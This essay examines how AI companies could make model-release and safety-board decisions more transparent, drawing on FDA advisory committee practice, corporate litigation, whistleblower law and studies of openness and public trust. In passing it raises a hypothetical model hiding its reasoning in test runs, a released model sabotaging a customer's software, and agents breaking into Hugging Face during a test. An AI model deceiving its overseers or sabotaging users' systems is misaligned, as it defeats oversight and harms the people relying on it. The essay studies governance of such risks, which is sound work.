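The US government can use the state secrets privilege to remove evidence from a case altogether. The Supreme Court's main ruling on the privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows the risk of trusting such claims. Three widows had sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, contained very little about the secret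 equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. A later court found no fraud, since details of the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time. But a judge who had read the report could have considered releasing part of it.

### How an FDA advisory committee works

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of outside experts, mostly doctors and scientists, plus representatives of patients and consumers. The FDA decides many applications without a panel and usually saves panels for difficult cases. Unlike a jury, the panel deliberates in public, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires open meetings.

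The process starts with the company and the FDA each writing briefing papers that cover the trial results, the proposed label and plans for monitoring the drug once it is on sale. The company can propose redactions, but the FDA decides what to remove, according to McGuireWoods' *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008). The agency normally posts the public versions at least two business days before the meeting. Readers can compare the company's account with one by government scientists who have examined the same data.

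Most meetings last a day. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, describe the usual order: the company and the FDA present their evidence, and the members question both, discuss the drug among themselves, and then vote on questions the FDA has written. Anyone who has signed up can address the panel during the open public hearing, and the speakers are often patients or their families.

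The FDA can close part of an advisory committee meeting to protect trade secrets, under the same list of grounds as the Sunshine Act. It rarely needs to close a whole meeting. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Only two were so closed that the researchers couldn't identify the topic.

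Outsiders can later check the transcript to see whether anyone foresaw a problem. Chan and Markou give the example of the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device whose trials had followed patients for two years. Some panel members warned that this was too short. Serious complications often appeared after about ten years, and nearly 40% of patients had the band removed.

After the meeting, FDA staff weigh the panel's advice in private and make the decision. When the agency approves a new drug, it publishes its scientific reviews. Until 2025, it usually did not publish its reasons for rejecting a drug unless it later approved that drug.

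### How often the FDA departs from the advice

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 panel votes, or 88%. When the two disagreed on new drugs, whether the FDA was stricter or more lenient than the panels depends on when the comparison is made.

| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted in line after one year | FDA had acted in line by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
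| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The FDA was much more likely to eventually approve a drug its panel had opposed than to reject one the panel had supported. Many of those approvals came years later, when the company may have had new evidence. The median wait was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 after a positive one. The agency rarely asked the panel to look again, so members who had objected usually had no chance to say whether any new evidence answered their objections.

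*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) reports a seemingly opposite result for 2008 to 2015. When the FDA disagreed with its panels, it tended to be less willing than they were to approve products. But the study followed each decision for only one year, so it counted slow approvals as refusals and missed later approvals of drugs the panels had opposed.

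They also found the FDA less willing than its panels to act on dangers from products already on sale. It departed from 13 of 27 recommendations on safety actions, and in 12 of those it did less within the year than the panel wanted, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. But Daval and colleagues found that the agency followed 23 of 26 safety votes in their own sample of drug meetings, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

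High agreement doesn't prove that panels influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that panelists may simply predict what the FDA would do, or that the FDA may arrange the panel to get the answer it wants. The FDA also writes the panel's questions. Panels voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until further trial results were available, and the FDA approved both without waiting.

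Because the advisory panel's vote is public, outsiders can at least see when the FDA overrides it. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after the panel voted almost unanimously against it. Three advisers resigned in protest. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its executives have ever overruled its Safety Advisory Group.

### Voting one at a time or all at once

Until 2007, panel members voted aloud in turn, explaining each vote as they cast it. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

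FDA advisory committees switched to simultaneous voting on August 1, 2007. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains why. The agency worried that early votes would sway later ones, and that a "passionate public" in the room might make this worse. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted each opinion to be identified with the expert who held it. Members now usually press buttons at the same moment, and the panel learns who voted which way and why only afterward.

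Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from voting in turn to voting together to measure how often members had followed one another. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted together. Unanimity could have fallen because the later drugs were harder to judge, so Newham and Midjord built a mathematical model to separate herding from other causes.

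In the model, each member privately assesses the evidence and gets it wrong about 20% of the time. Some members vote on that assessment alone, while others also learn from the votes before theirs. A simplified example shows why following can be sensible for each member and bad for the panel. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad. The first two members vote yes, and the third privately thinks the drug is bad. Each assessment is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds that the drug is good are:

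1 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1

The third member should conclude that the drug is probably good and vote yes. Suppose half the members would reason this way and the other half would vote on their own assessment. After two yes votes, the third vote would be yes 90% of the time for a good drug and 60% of the time for a bad one. It should therefore raise the odds that the drug is good by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 4 for an independent vote. If the FDA treats it as independent, it will be too confident in the drug, and it may never learn of the member's doubts.

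Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. Temporary members were more likely to be followers than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). This matters because temporary members made up half of the voting members from 2017 to 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

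Chan and Markou think herding is only part of the explanation. They studied transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016 and found that the discussions before the vote became broader after 2007. They measured breadth with software that places words with similar meanings close together, calculating how widely each meeting's words were spread. Once they accounted for the broader discussions, the direct effect of the voting rule on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They reason that members who can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to question those colleagues beforehand.

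| | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| Share of questions addressed to a fellow voting member | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Panel recommended approval | 78 of 116 drugs (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs that later got a first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

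The panels did not become stricter, so they may have become better at telling good drugs from bad ones. The evidence for this is suggestive. Only 11 drugs were withdrawn, too few for a statistically significant result, and the newer drugs had been on the market for less time. The fall in boxed warnings remained when the researchers accounted for the shorter time. But every panel changed its rule on the same day, which left no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest.

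Speaking order may matter even when members vote at the same time. RAPS (2013) reported on a study of one medical device panel in which members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority under both voting methods. Herding alone would produce the opposite pattern. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) found that deliberation made FDA panels significantly more accurate, but that changing the rules for deliberation did not always help.

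None of these studies compares open panels with closed ones, because the meetings were public both before and after 2007. They show that experts can have a productive discussion in front of an audience and that a small change in procedure can improve it, but not whether the same experts would have said more in private.

### Fewer panels and more published rejections

The FDA chooses when to consult a panel, and it has been consulting panels less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that went to a panel fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

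In September 2025 the FDA's head of drug evaluation, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs because "I don't think they're needed." Critics quoted in KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* said this would shield the agency's decisions from public scrutiny. Tidmarsh appeared to soften his position and resigned in November. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven panels in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against three of the seven, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote.

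The agency also experimented with "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Critics called them one-sided, and Daval and a colleague questioned whether they met the legal requirements for advisory committees, RAPS reported.

Regular FDA panels returned in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap (BioSpace, *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*). In June a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides with little evidence behind them. Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026) called this a victory for the health secretary's agenda. The public could watch that vote, but public access doesn't make a panel independent or strengthen its evidence.

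On September 30 the FDA began a national drive to recruit panel members. By December it again had an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*), so its policy on panels could easily change once more.

While panels became rarer, the FDA began to publish the complete response letters it sends to companies when it turns down their applications. These letters list the problems with an application, and companies used to control most of what the public learned about them. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned about 14% of the points the agency had made. Seven letters noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

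In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 complete response letters, but all concerned drugs it had later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA went further in September, releasing 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. Staff redact each letter separately.

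The FDA stopped publishing complete response letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice, then released 14 on July 10, according to Fierce Biotech. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors can now compare a company's statements with the agency's reasons for not approving a drug and use any discrepancy in a lawsuit.

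The health newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* welcomed the letters but argued that they can't replace panels, because they contain only the FDA's thinking. They also arrive after the decision, when outside experts can no longer influence it.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Rejection letters would be easier to adopt for AI than panels. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned the reasons from OpenAI itself, as patients once learned from drug companies why their drugs had been rejected. A letter listing the failed tests and the changes needed would take little extra work and could leave out anything useful to an attacker. But the FDA's letters are informative because the agency has no product to sell. An AI company writing its own letter would have the same incentives as drug companies had when they wrote press releases about their rejected drugs, unless an outside assessor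 wrote or checked the letter.

A full panel would be much harder to fit into the time available. The FDA normally aims to complete its review of a new drug within six to ten months of accepting the application, and the clinical trials have usually finished before the panel meets. The US government's framework for AI allows up to 30 days, and OpenAI gave the public even less notice of Astra. The law on advisory committees normally requires 15 days' notice of a meeting, and the FDA also has to find experts and check them for conflicts of interest. A standing panel could work faster, but many people who understand frontier models well have worked for or been paid by the companies.

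The panel would also have to decide what it was judging. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, and a company often needs permission to change the label or the manufacturing process. An AI company can retrain a model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools within weeks. The panel's advice would cover only one version with one set of protections, so someone would have to decide which later changes were large enough to need another review. The advice would also come too late for some risks. An unapproved drug is mostly confined to trials, but a company may already be using an unreleased model for its own work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

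The FDA's rule on trade secrets is a poor guide to handling dangerous test results, because it mainly protects a company's commercial interests. The courts' methods for handling classified evidence fit better. A public summary could give about as much detail as OpenAI did on Astra's attacks, and a few authorized readers could examine the attacks themselves. The six strange test runs would need even less protection, since knowing that a model's written reasoning sometimes skips a step doesn't help anyone attack a hospital. The public would lose the most from secrecy where the danger depends on details, such as when judging whether a new safeguard would stop an expert from building a biological weapon.

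AI reviews also lack the second set of briefing papers that FDA scientists write for drug panels. Those panels can discuss a product usefully in a day partly because the scientists have already analyzed the company's data and written down their disagreements. A panel on Astra would have had only a system card to read, and would have spent much of its time trying to learn what OpenAI had left out.

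Simultaneous voting is the easiest part to copy. A safety board could adopt it in a closed meeting without any risk to security. Chan and Markou caution that their findings come from temporary outside advisers watched by the public, and that the effect might be smaller in private. But they suggest it could be larger among permanent colleagues, who risk more by disagreeing. If board members depend on the chief executive for their positions, simultaneous voting would at least stop them from waiting to see how the executive's allies voted.

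## Lawsuits, rivals and the written record inside a company

Courts, legislatures and the FDA are public bodies, so outsiders have some claim to see how they work, but nobody outside OpenAI has a general right to read its records. If OpenAI published its safety board's minutes, rivals could study them and people suing the company could quote them. Lawyers can also demand unpublished minutes in a lawsuit, so the prospect of outside readers already affects what people at AI companies write down.

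### Shareholders, trade secrets and competition law

Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the people their business affects. But in Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. If criminals used Astra to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue for its losses afterward, but it could not demand to see beforehand how the board had weighed the danger.

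The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that described a training method in published minutes would permanently lose protection for it. AI companies do go to court over such secrets. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing its secrets through a former xAI engineer, and a judge dismissed the case in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). A rival would gain much more from an account of how OpenAI trains a model to resist jailbreaks than from learning that two of five board members wanted to delay the launch.

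Companies that discuss their plans in public can also break competition law. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of inviting its only rival to end a price war. Valassis made the offer on a call with stock analysts, where the rival could hear it. An AI executive might tell an open meeting that the company would hold back a model if Google did the same. Even if the executive was thinking only of safety, a competition lawyer could interpret this as an offer to restrict supply. Releasing the minutes after the launch would partly solve this problem, though the company would still have to cut any remarks about its next model.

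### A warning can show what the company knew

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose the researcher with six strange test runs emails her manager that the model may be hiding its reasoning. The company releases the model, which later sabotages a customer's software. The customer's lawyers would want that email, because negligence is easier to prove against a company that knew about a danger.

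In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford for a passenger badly burned in a Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The court based its decision partly on Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness. If Ford had never run the tests, the passenger's lawyers would have had less evidence to show the jury.

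Lawyers therefore often tell employees to be careful about what they write, or to send sensitive questions through the legal department. Attorney-client privilege protects a request for legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The researcher's test logs would still come out in a lawsuit, perhaps without her explanation of why they worried her.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records help a responsible developer in court. American courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would do, even if the rest of the industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court faulted the owner of tugboats that had no working radio, although tugboats commonly went without one. A developer that followed a respected safety standard and recorded its reasons could use those records to show it acted reasonably. The paper cites research on the nuclear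 industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said good documentation could reduce a company's liability.

That argument is convincing for a company that investigates the six runs, finds a fault in the test software and writes this down, but less so for one that records the warning and launches without investigating. Fear of lawsuits probably discourages record-keeping most at companies that don't intend to act on what they learn, and those are the companies whose records outsiders would most need to see.

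### Silence can show that directors ignored safety

Directors can also get into trouble over missing records. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream company, found listeria in its plants five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings did not mention listeria, although they noted that a sanitation audit had gone well. In early 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled everything it had made.

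A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors for failing to oversee the company. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) wrote for the court that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must then pay attention to the information it produces. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. These facts, together with what the minutes left out, were enough to infer that the directors had not tried. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed government food rules, but the court replied that this showed only what managers had done. By the same reasoning, an AI company could comply with SB 53 and still have directors who never asked about safety.

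The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The court let the main claim against the directors proceed, in part because no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety and the board had not regularly discussed it. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Blue Bell's directors also settled. Neither case went to trial, and judges must read the facts in the shareholders' favor at that early stage, so these rulings don't prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

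After the Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed the importance of documenting safety oversight in a form the company could give to shareholders. This gives directors a reason to put safety on the agenda, but they can do so without discussing it well. Strine acknowledged that courts had dismissed similar claims even after illegal or deadly failures, including one case in which defective General Motors cars had killed customers, because the boards at least had a monitoring system. A safety board could satisfy the same test with a quarterly presentation that nobody questioned.

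Shareholders who bring these cases are suing over the company's losses, so they would have little to sue about if a model harmed thousands of outsiders but made money for its developer.

### What shareholders can read

The shareholder in the Blue Bell case had used a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records before they sue, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating possible wrongdoing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are incorporated in Delaware, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state.

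In March 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mainly to formal records, including board minutes. A shareholder who wants emails or text messages must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025). The company can also require the shareholder to keep the records confidential. The change does not limit discovery in a lawsuit, but shareholders often need the records to write a complaint strong enough to reach discovery.

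*Another "Minute About Minutes"* (Renck, 2026) describes an August 2026 case involving the software company Dayforce. The company's minutes differed from what it had told shareholders about a merger, and its directors had apparently met in private sessions without separate minutes. Older rulings suggested that such gaps could entitle shareholders to informal records. The court found good reason to investigate the board but still refused to grant access to those records, because the shareholders had not met the new standard of proof.

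A company with no minutes may be worse off than one with vague minutes. If formal records don't exist, a court can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent," according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). The safest course is therefore to keep minutes that record that a safety discussion took place but little of what anyone said.

Cooley's list of records that shareholders can inspect also includes materials given to the board or its committees for their decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, but its Safety Advisory Group reports to executives. A shareholder could obtain a warning much more easily if it was in the committee's papers for a decision than if it stayed with the advisory group. Executives who want to avoid lawsuits might therefore prefer to keep warnings within the advisory group. The Blue Bell ruling is a reason to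 pass them to the board, because directors who never hear about dangers may be accused of not wanting to know.

### Protecting people who report danger

Other industries have tried to protect frank safety reports from lawsuits and punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

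The Federal Aviation Administration started a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

Congress has kept crash investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits. It also passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to outside patient safety organizations without making those reports available to people who sue.

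| System | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | The reporter's identity; the FAA can't use the report to punish the reporter | Accidents and crimes; violations the FAA discovers in other ways |
| US crash investigations | The safety board's final report can't be evidence in a suit for damages | The public can read the report, and courts can use investigators' factual findings |
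| Patient Safety Act | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organization | Medical records and other information kept separately |

The rule on crash reports shows that a government can publish a finding without letting people use it to win damages. A law could treat an AI company's safety minutes the same way. Employees would have less reason to fear that a frank remark would cost their employer millions of dollars, though publication would still embarrass the company and inform its rivals, and victims would lose a useful piece of evidence.

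### Does protection lead to more reports?

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most incidents they reported. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the same law made it an offense not to report, so the increase can't be credited to protection alone. Nor does the increase show that flying became safer.

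American hospitals show that fear is only one reason people stay silent. In a 2012 review of Medicare patients, the health department's inspector general found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm those patients suffered. Staff usually failed to report harm because they did not realize they should. The patients had left the hospital in 2008, shortly before the rules under the Patient Safety Act took effect, so the review doesn't show whether the Act helped. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals told the inspector general that it was valuable, which is encouraging, though it is only their own opinion.

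The main objection is that protection can hide wrongdoing. A hospital might put an embarrassing report into the protected system to keep it from a patient's family. In 2014 Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to let surgeons use the Act to withhold the kind of incident report that state law already required hospitals to keep. An AI company could similarly try to label every bad test result a confidential safety report. A law could prevent this by protecting the researcher's theory about the six runs but leaving the test logs open to discovery.

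Aviation's reporting system would also be harder to run inside an AI company. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but perhaps five people know about a particular sabotage test, so executives could easily guess who had reported it. The researcher needs protection from her employer, whereas pilots mainly want it from the regulator.

### What lawsuits have revealed about release decisions

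Lawsuits have already revealed some information that AI companies would not have published themselves. The most relevant evidence comes from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the trial began in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a recorded deposition that the court watched in May. She said that when a new model was due for review by the company's deployment safety board, Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided it didn't need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026; Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat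 of Perjury*).

Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a claim in a complaint, because a witness who lies can be prosecuted, but it is still one person's account. Murati was describing what Altman told her, and her answer doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was judging his claims about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether jurors believed Murati.

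At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got a former employee, Rosie Campbell, to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The other cases have so far produced mostly allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. How OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT is a separate question from whether the product was as safe as the company claimed, but the states could use discovery to ask for records on both.

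The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. Internal schedules and messages could support or refute this.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Those warnings were already public, so the complaint reveals little about release decisions. But executives may learn from it that frank public statements about danger can be used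 as evidence against them.

Lawsuits are a slow and haphazard way to learn how companies make decisions. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so her testimony described events at least a year and a half old. The public heard it only because a wealthy rival sued over something else and took the case to trial. Most lawsuits settle, and companies can ask judges to seal sensitive documents.

### Whistleblowers

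An employee can reveal a problem much sooner than a lawsuit can. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. According to TechCrunch, the India deployment was one of the reasons OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman in 2023. Without a whistleblower, the public might not have learned of the tests until the 2026 trial.

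Kokotajlo took a large financial risk when he left OpenAI by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to make this promise, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the policy after Vox reported it in May 2024.

California's SB 53 now protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. An officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. Employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting.

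An engineer outside the safety staff may not qualify for these protections, although California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected crime or other violation to the government. Contractors don't qualify under SB 53, and neither law would clearly have protected Kokotajlo for speaking to a newspaper.

The researcher with the six strange runs would probably count as safety staff, but she might still not be protected, because she has only a suspicion. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Her case would be stronger if the company had promised in its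 public safety framework to investigate such results and then ignored them, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

She could also take her worry to the safety board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) suggests that such a board could act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. It could pass a report to the directors or advise an employee on legal help, while keeping sensitive information within a small group. This works only if employees trust the board and at least one member knows how to handle such cases. OpenAI's advisers may struggle to earn that trust as long as executives can decline to reappoint them, since those are the people they might have to report.

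The public may learn very little from even a successful report to the state. California's public records law does not cover these reports, and the attorney general doesn't have to announce what they contain. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of them in anonymous, combined form. Readers might see that several employees raised concerns, but not which company or model the concerns were about.

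## Does openness make people accept a decision?

Lawsuits and whistleblowers usually inform the public long after a company has decided. Many supporters of openness hope that people will trust a decision more if they can see how it is made.

That hope mixes two meanings of legitimacy. A decision can be legitimate in the sense that it deserves acceptance, for instance because the right people made it fairly and carefully, or in the sense that people do accept it. The political scientists Jenny de Fine Licht and Daniel Naurin (2010) use the word in the second sense in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, to mean a public belief that the decision-makers have the right to decide and that others should accept the result.

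Surveys and experiments can measure whether people accept a decision, but not whether they should. A company might win support for a reckless release by presenting it well, or lose support for a sensible one by explaining it honestly. If people have a claim to see how someone accepted a risk on their behalf, they still have that claim when what they see makes them angry.

### Published reasons and full openness

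*Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) reports a set of Swedish experiments in which people read short stories about representatives making decisions at a school. The stories varied in how much they revealed about how the representatives decided. Readers accepted the process more readily if they learned some of the reasoning, and a careful explanation after a closed meeting could be enough. Full openness did better only when the discussion was close to ideal, with rational arguments and members who respected one another.

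A safety board would often fail that test even when it was working well. The most useful discussion of the researcher's six strange test runs might include interruptions, bad guesses and a head of product who changes his mind. An outsider might prefer a smoother meeting in which nobody mentioned the runs.

Reasons seem to help with other decisions too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, report that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer in experiments with 4,250 people and three kinds of decision.

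Secrecy can reduce support for a decision. During the European Union's trade talks with the United States and Canada, critics complained that officials were negotiating in secret. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* tested whether secrecy affects public support, using an experiment within a representative German survey, and found that secret negotiations reduced support for the resulting policy. This fits the school experiments, because neither result suggests that a company should stay silent.

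It is less clear that people respond to openness itself. In de Fine Licht's experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in *Transparency actually*, people who thought a political decision had been made openly judged the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impression of openness depended largely on cues, such as an outside source's statement that the process was open. The amount of information decision-makers actually revealed had no direct effect on acceptance.

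Merely knowing that one has a right to information may do even less for trust. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin report two survey experiments in which they told some participants about their rights under freedom of information law. This tended to leave participants' trust in government agencies unchanged or lower it slightly.

### Regulators and cultures

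None of these experiments concerned the release of an AI model. The nearest is *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, a Dutch study of regulators deciding what to do about an organization that had broken the rules. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 adults chosen to resemble the Dutch population. Each read about one of three regulators, which oversaw financial markets, health care or education.

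In the story, the regulator first gave the offender a second chance, because a penalty might also hurt its staff and customers. A year later, it imposed a heavy penalty. One group of participants learned only what the regulator had decided. A second group also read how it had reached the second decision, including the hearings it had held. A third group read the decisions and the reason for the second one, which was mainly to protect vulnerable people. A fourth group read all of this, and a control group read only a general description of the regulator.

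| Regulator | People who said they knew fairly well what it did | Did information about the decisions raise trust? | Did reasons raise trust more than other information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | 28% | No clear effect | No |
| Health care | 54% | Yes | No |
| Education | 59% | Yes | Yes |

Overall, the effect was small, with the text people read accounting for about 2% of the variation in their trust. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that finance may be too abstract and technical for a short account to make people feel closer to the financial regulator. The same could be true of AI testing. Participants rated the education decision as the hardest of the three, which may be why giving reasons helped most there. A decision to launch a model with dangerous abilities would be hard in a similar way.

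The study probably makes openness look somewhat better than it would for an AI company. Everyone outside the control group learned that the regulator had punished an offender, and people generally liked the penalty better than the second chance. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been approval of the regulator for acting. A company explaining why it is launching its own product can't count on that approval. The study also presented hearings only through a short description, so it provides little evidence about the effect of letting the public watch them.

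*A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports earlier experiments with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. In each country, some students read a full account of how their government had reached a decision, while a control group read no account. The Dutch students who read the account trusted the government about as much as those who did not. The Korean students who read it rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than the control group did, a large drop, but rated its honesty and goodwill about the same.

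The researchers had expected a worse reaction in South Korea, where people are more accepting of hierarchy and may expect more of those in charge. But the Dutch students read about local air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft, so the topic may explain some of the difference. The experiment on decision-making was also small, with apparently fewer than 60 students in each country. Its evidence that openness can lower trust is stronger than its evidence that national culture is the reason.

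### Why seeing more can lower trust

People may misread normal professional behavior. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe British surgeons who objected to a plan to put cameras in operating rooms. The surgeons often worked to loud rock music, which helped them concentrate for hours but might have looked careless to a patient. Similarly, safety staff joking about a model's failed attempt at sabotage might alarm anyone who had never worked with them.

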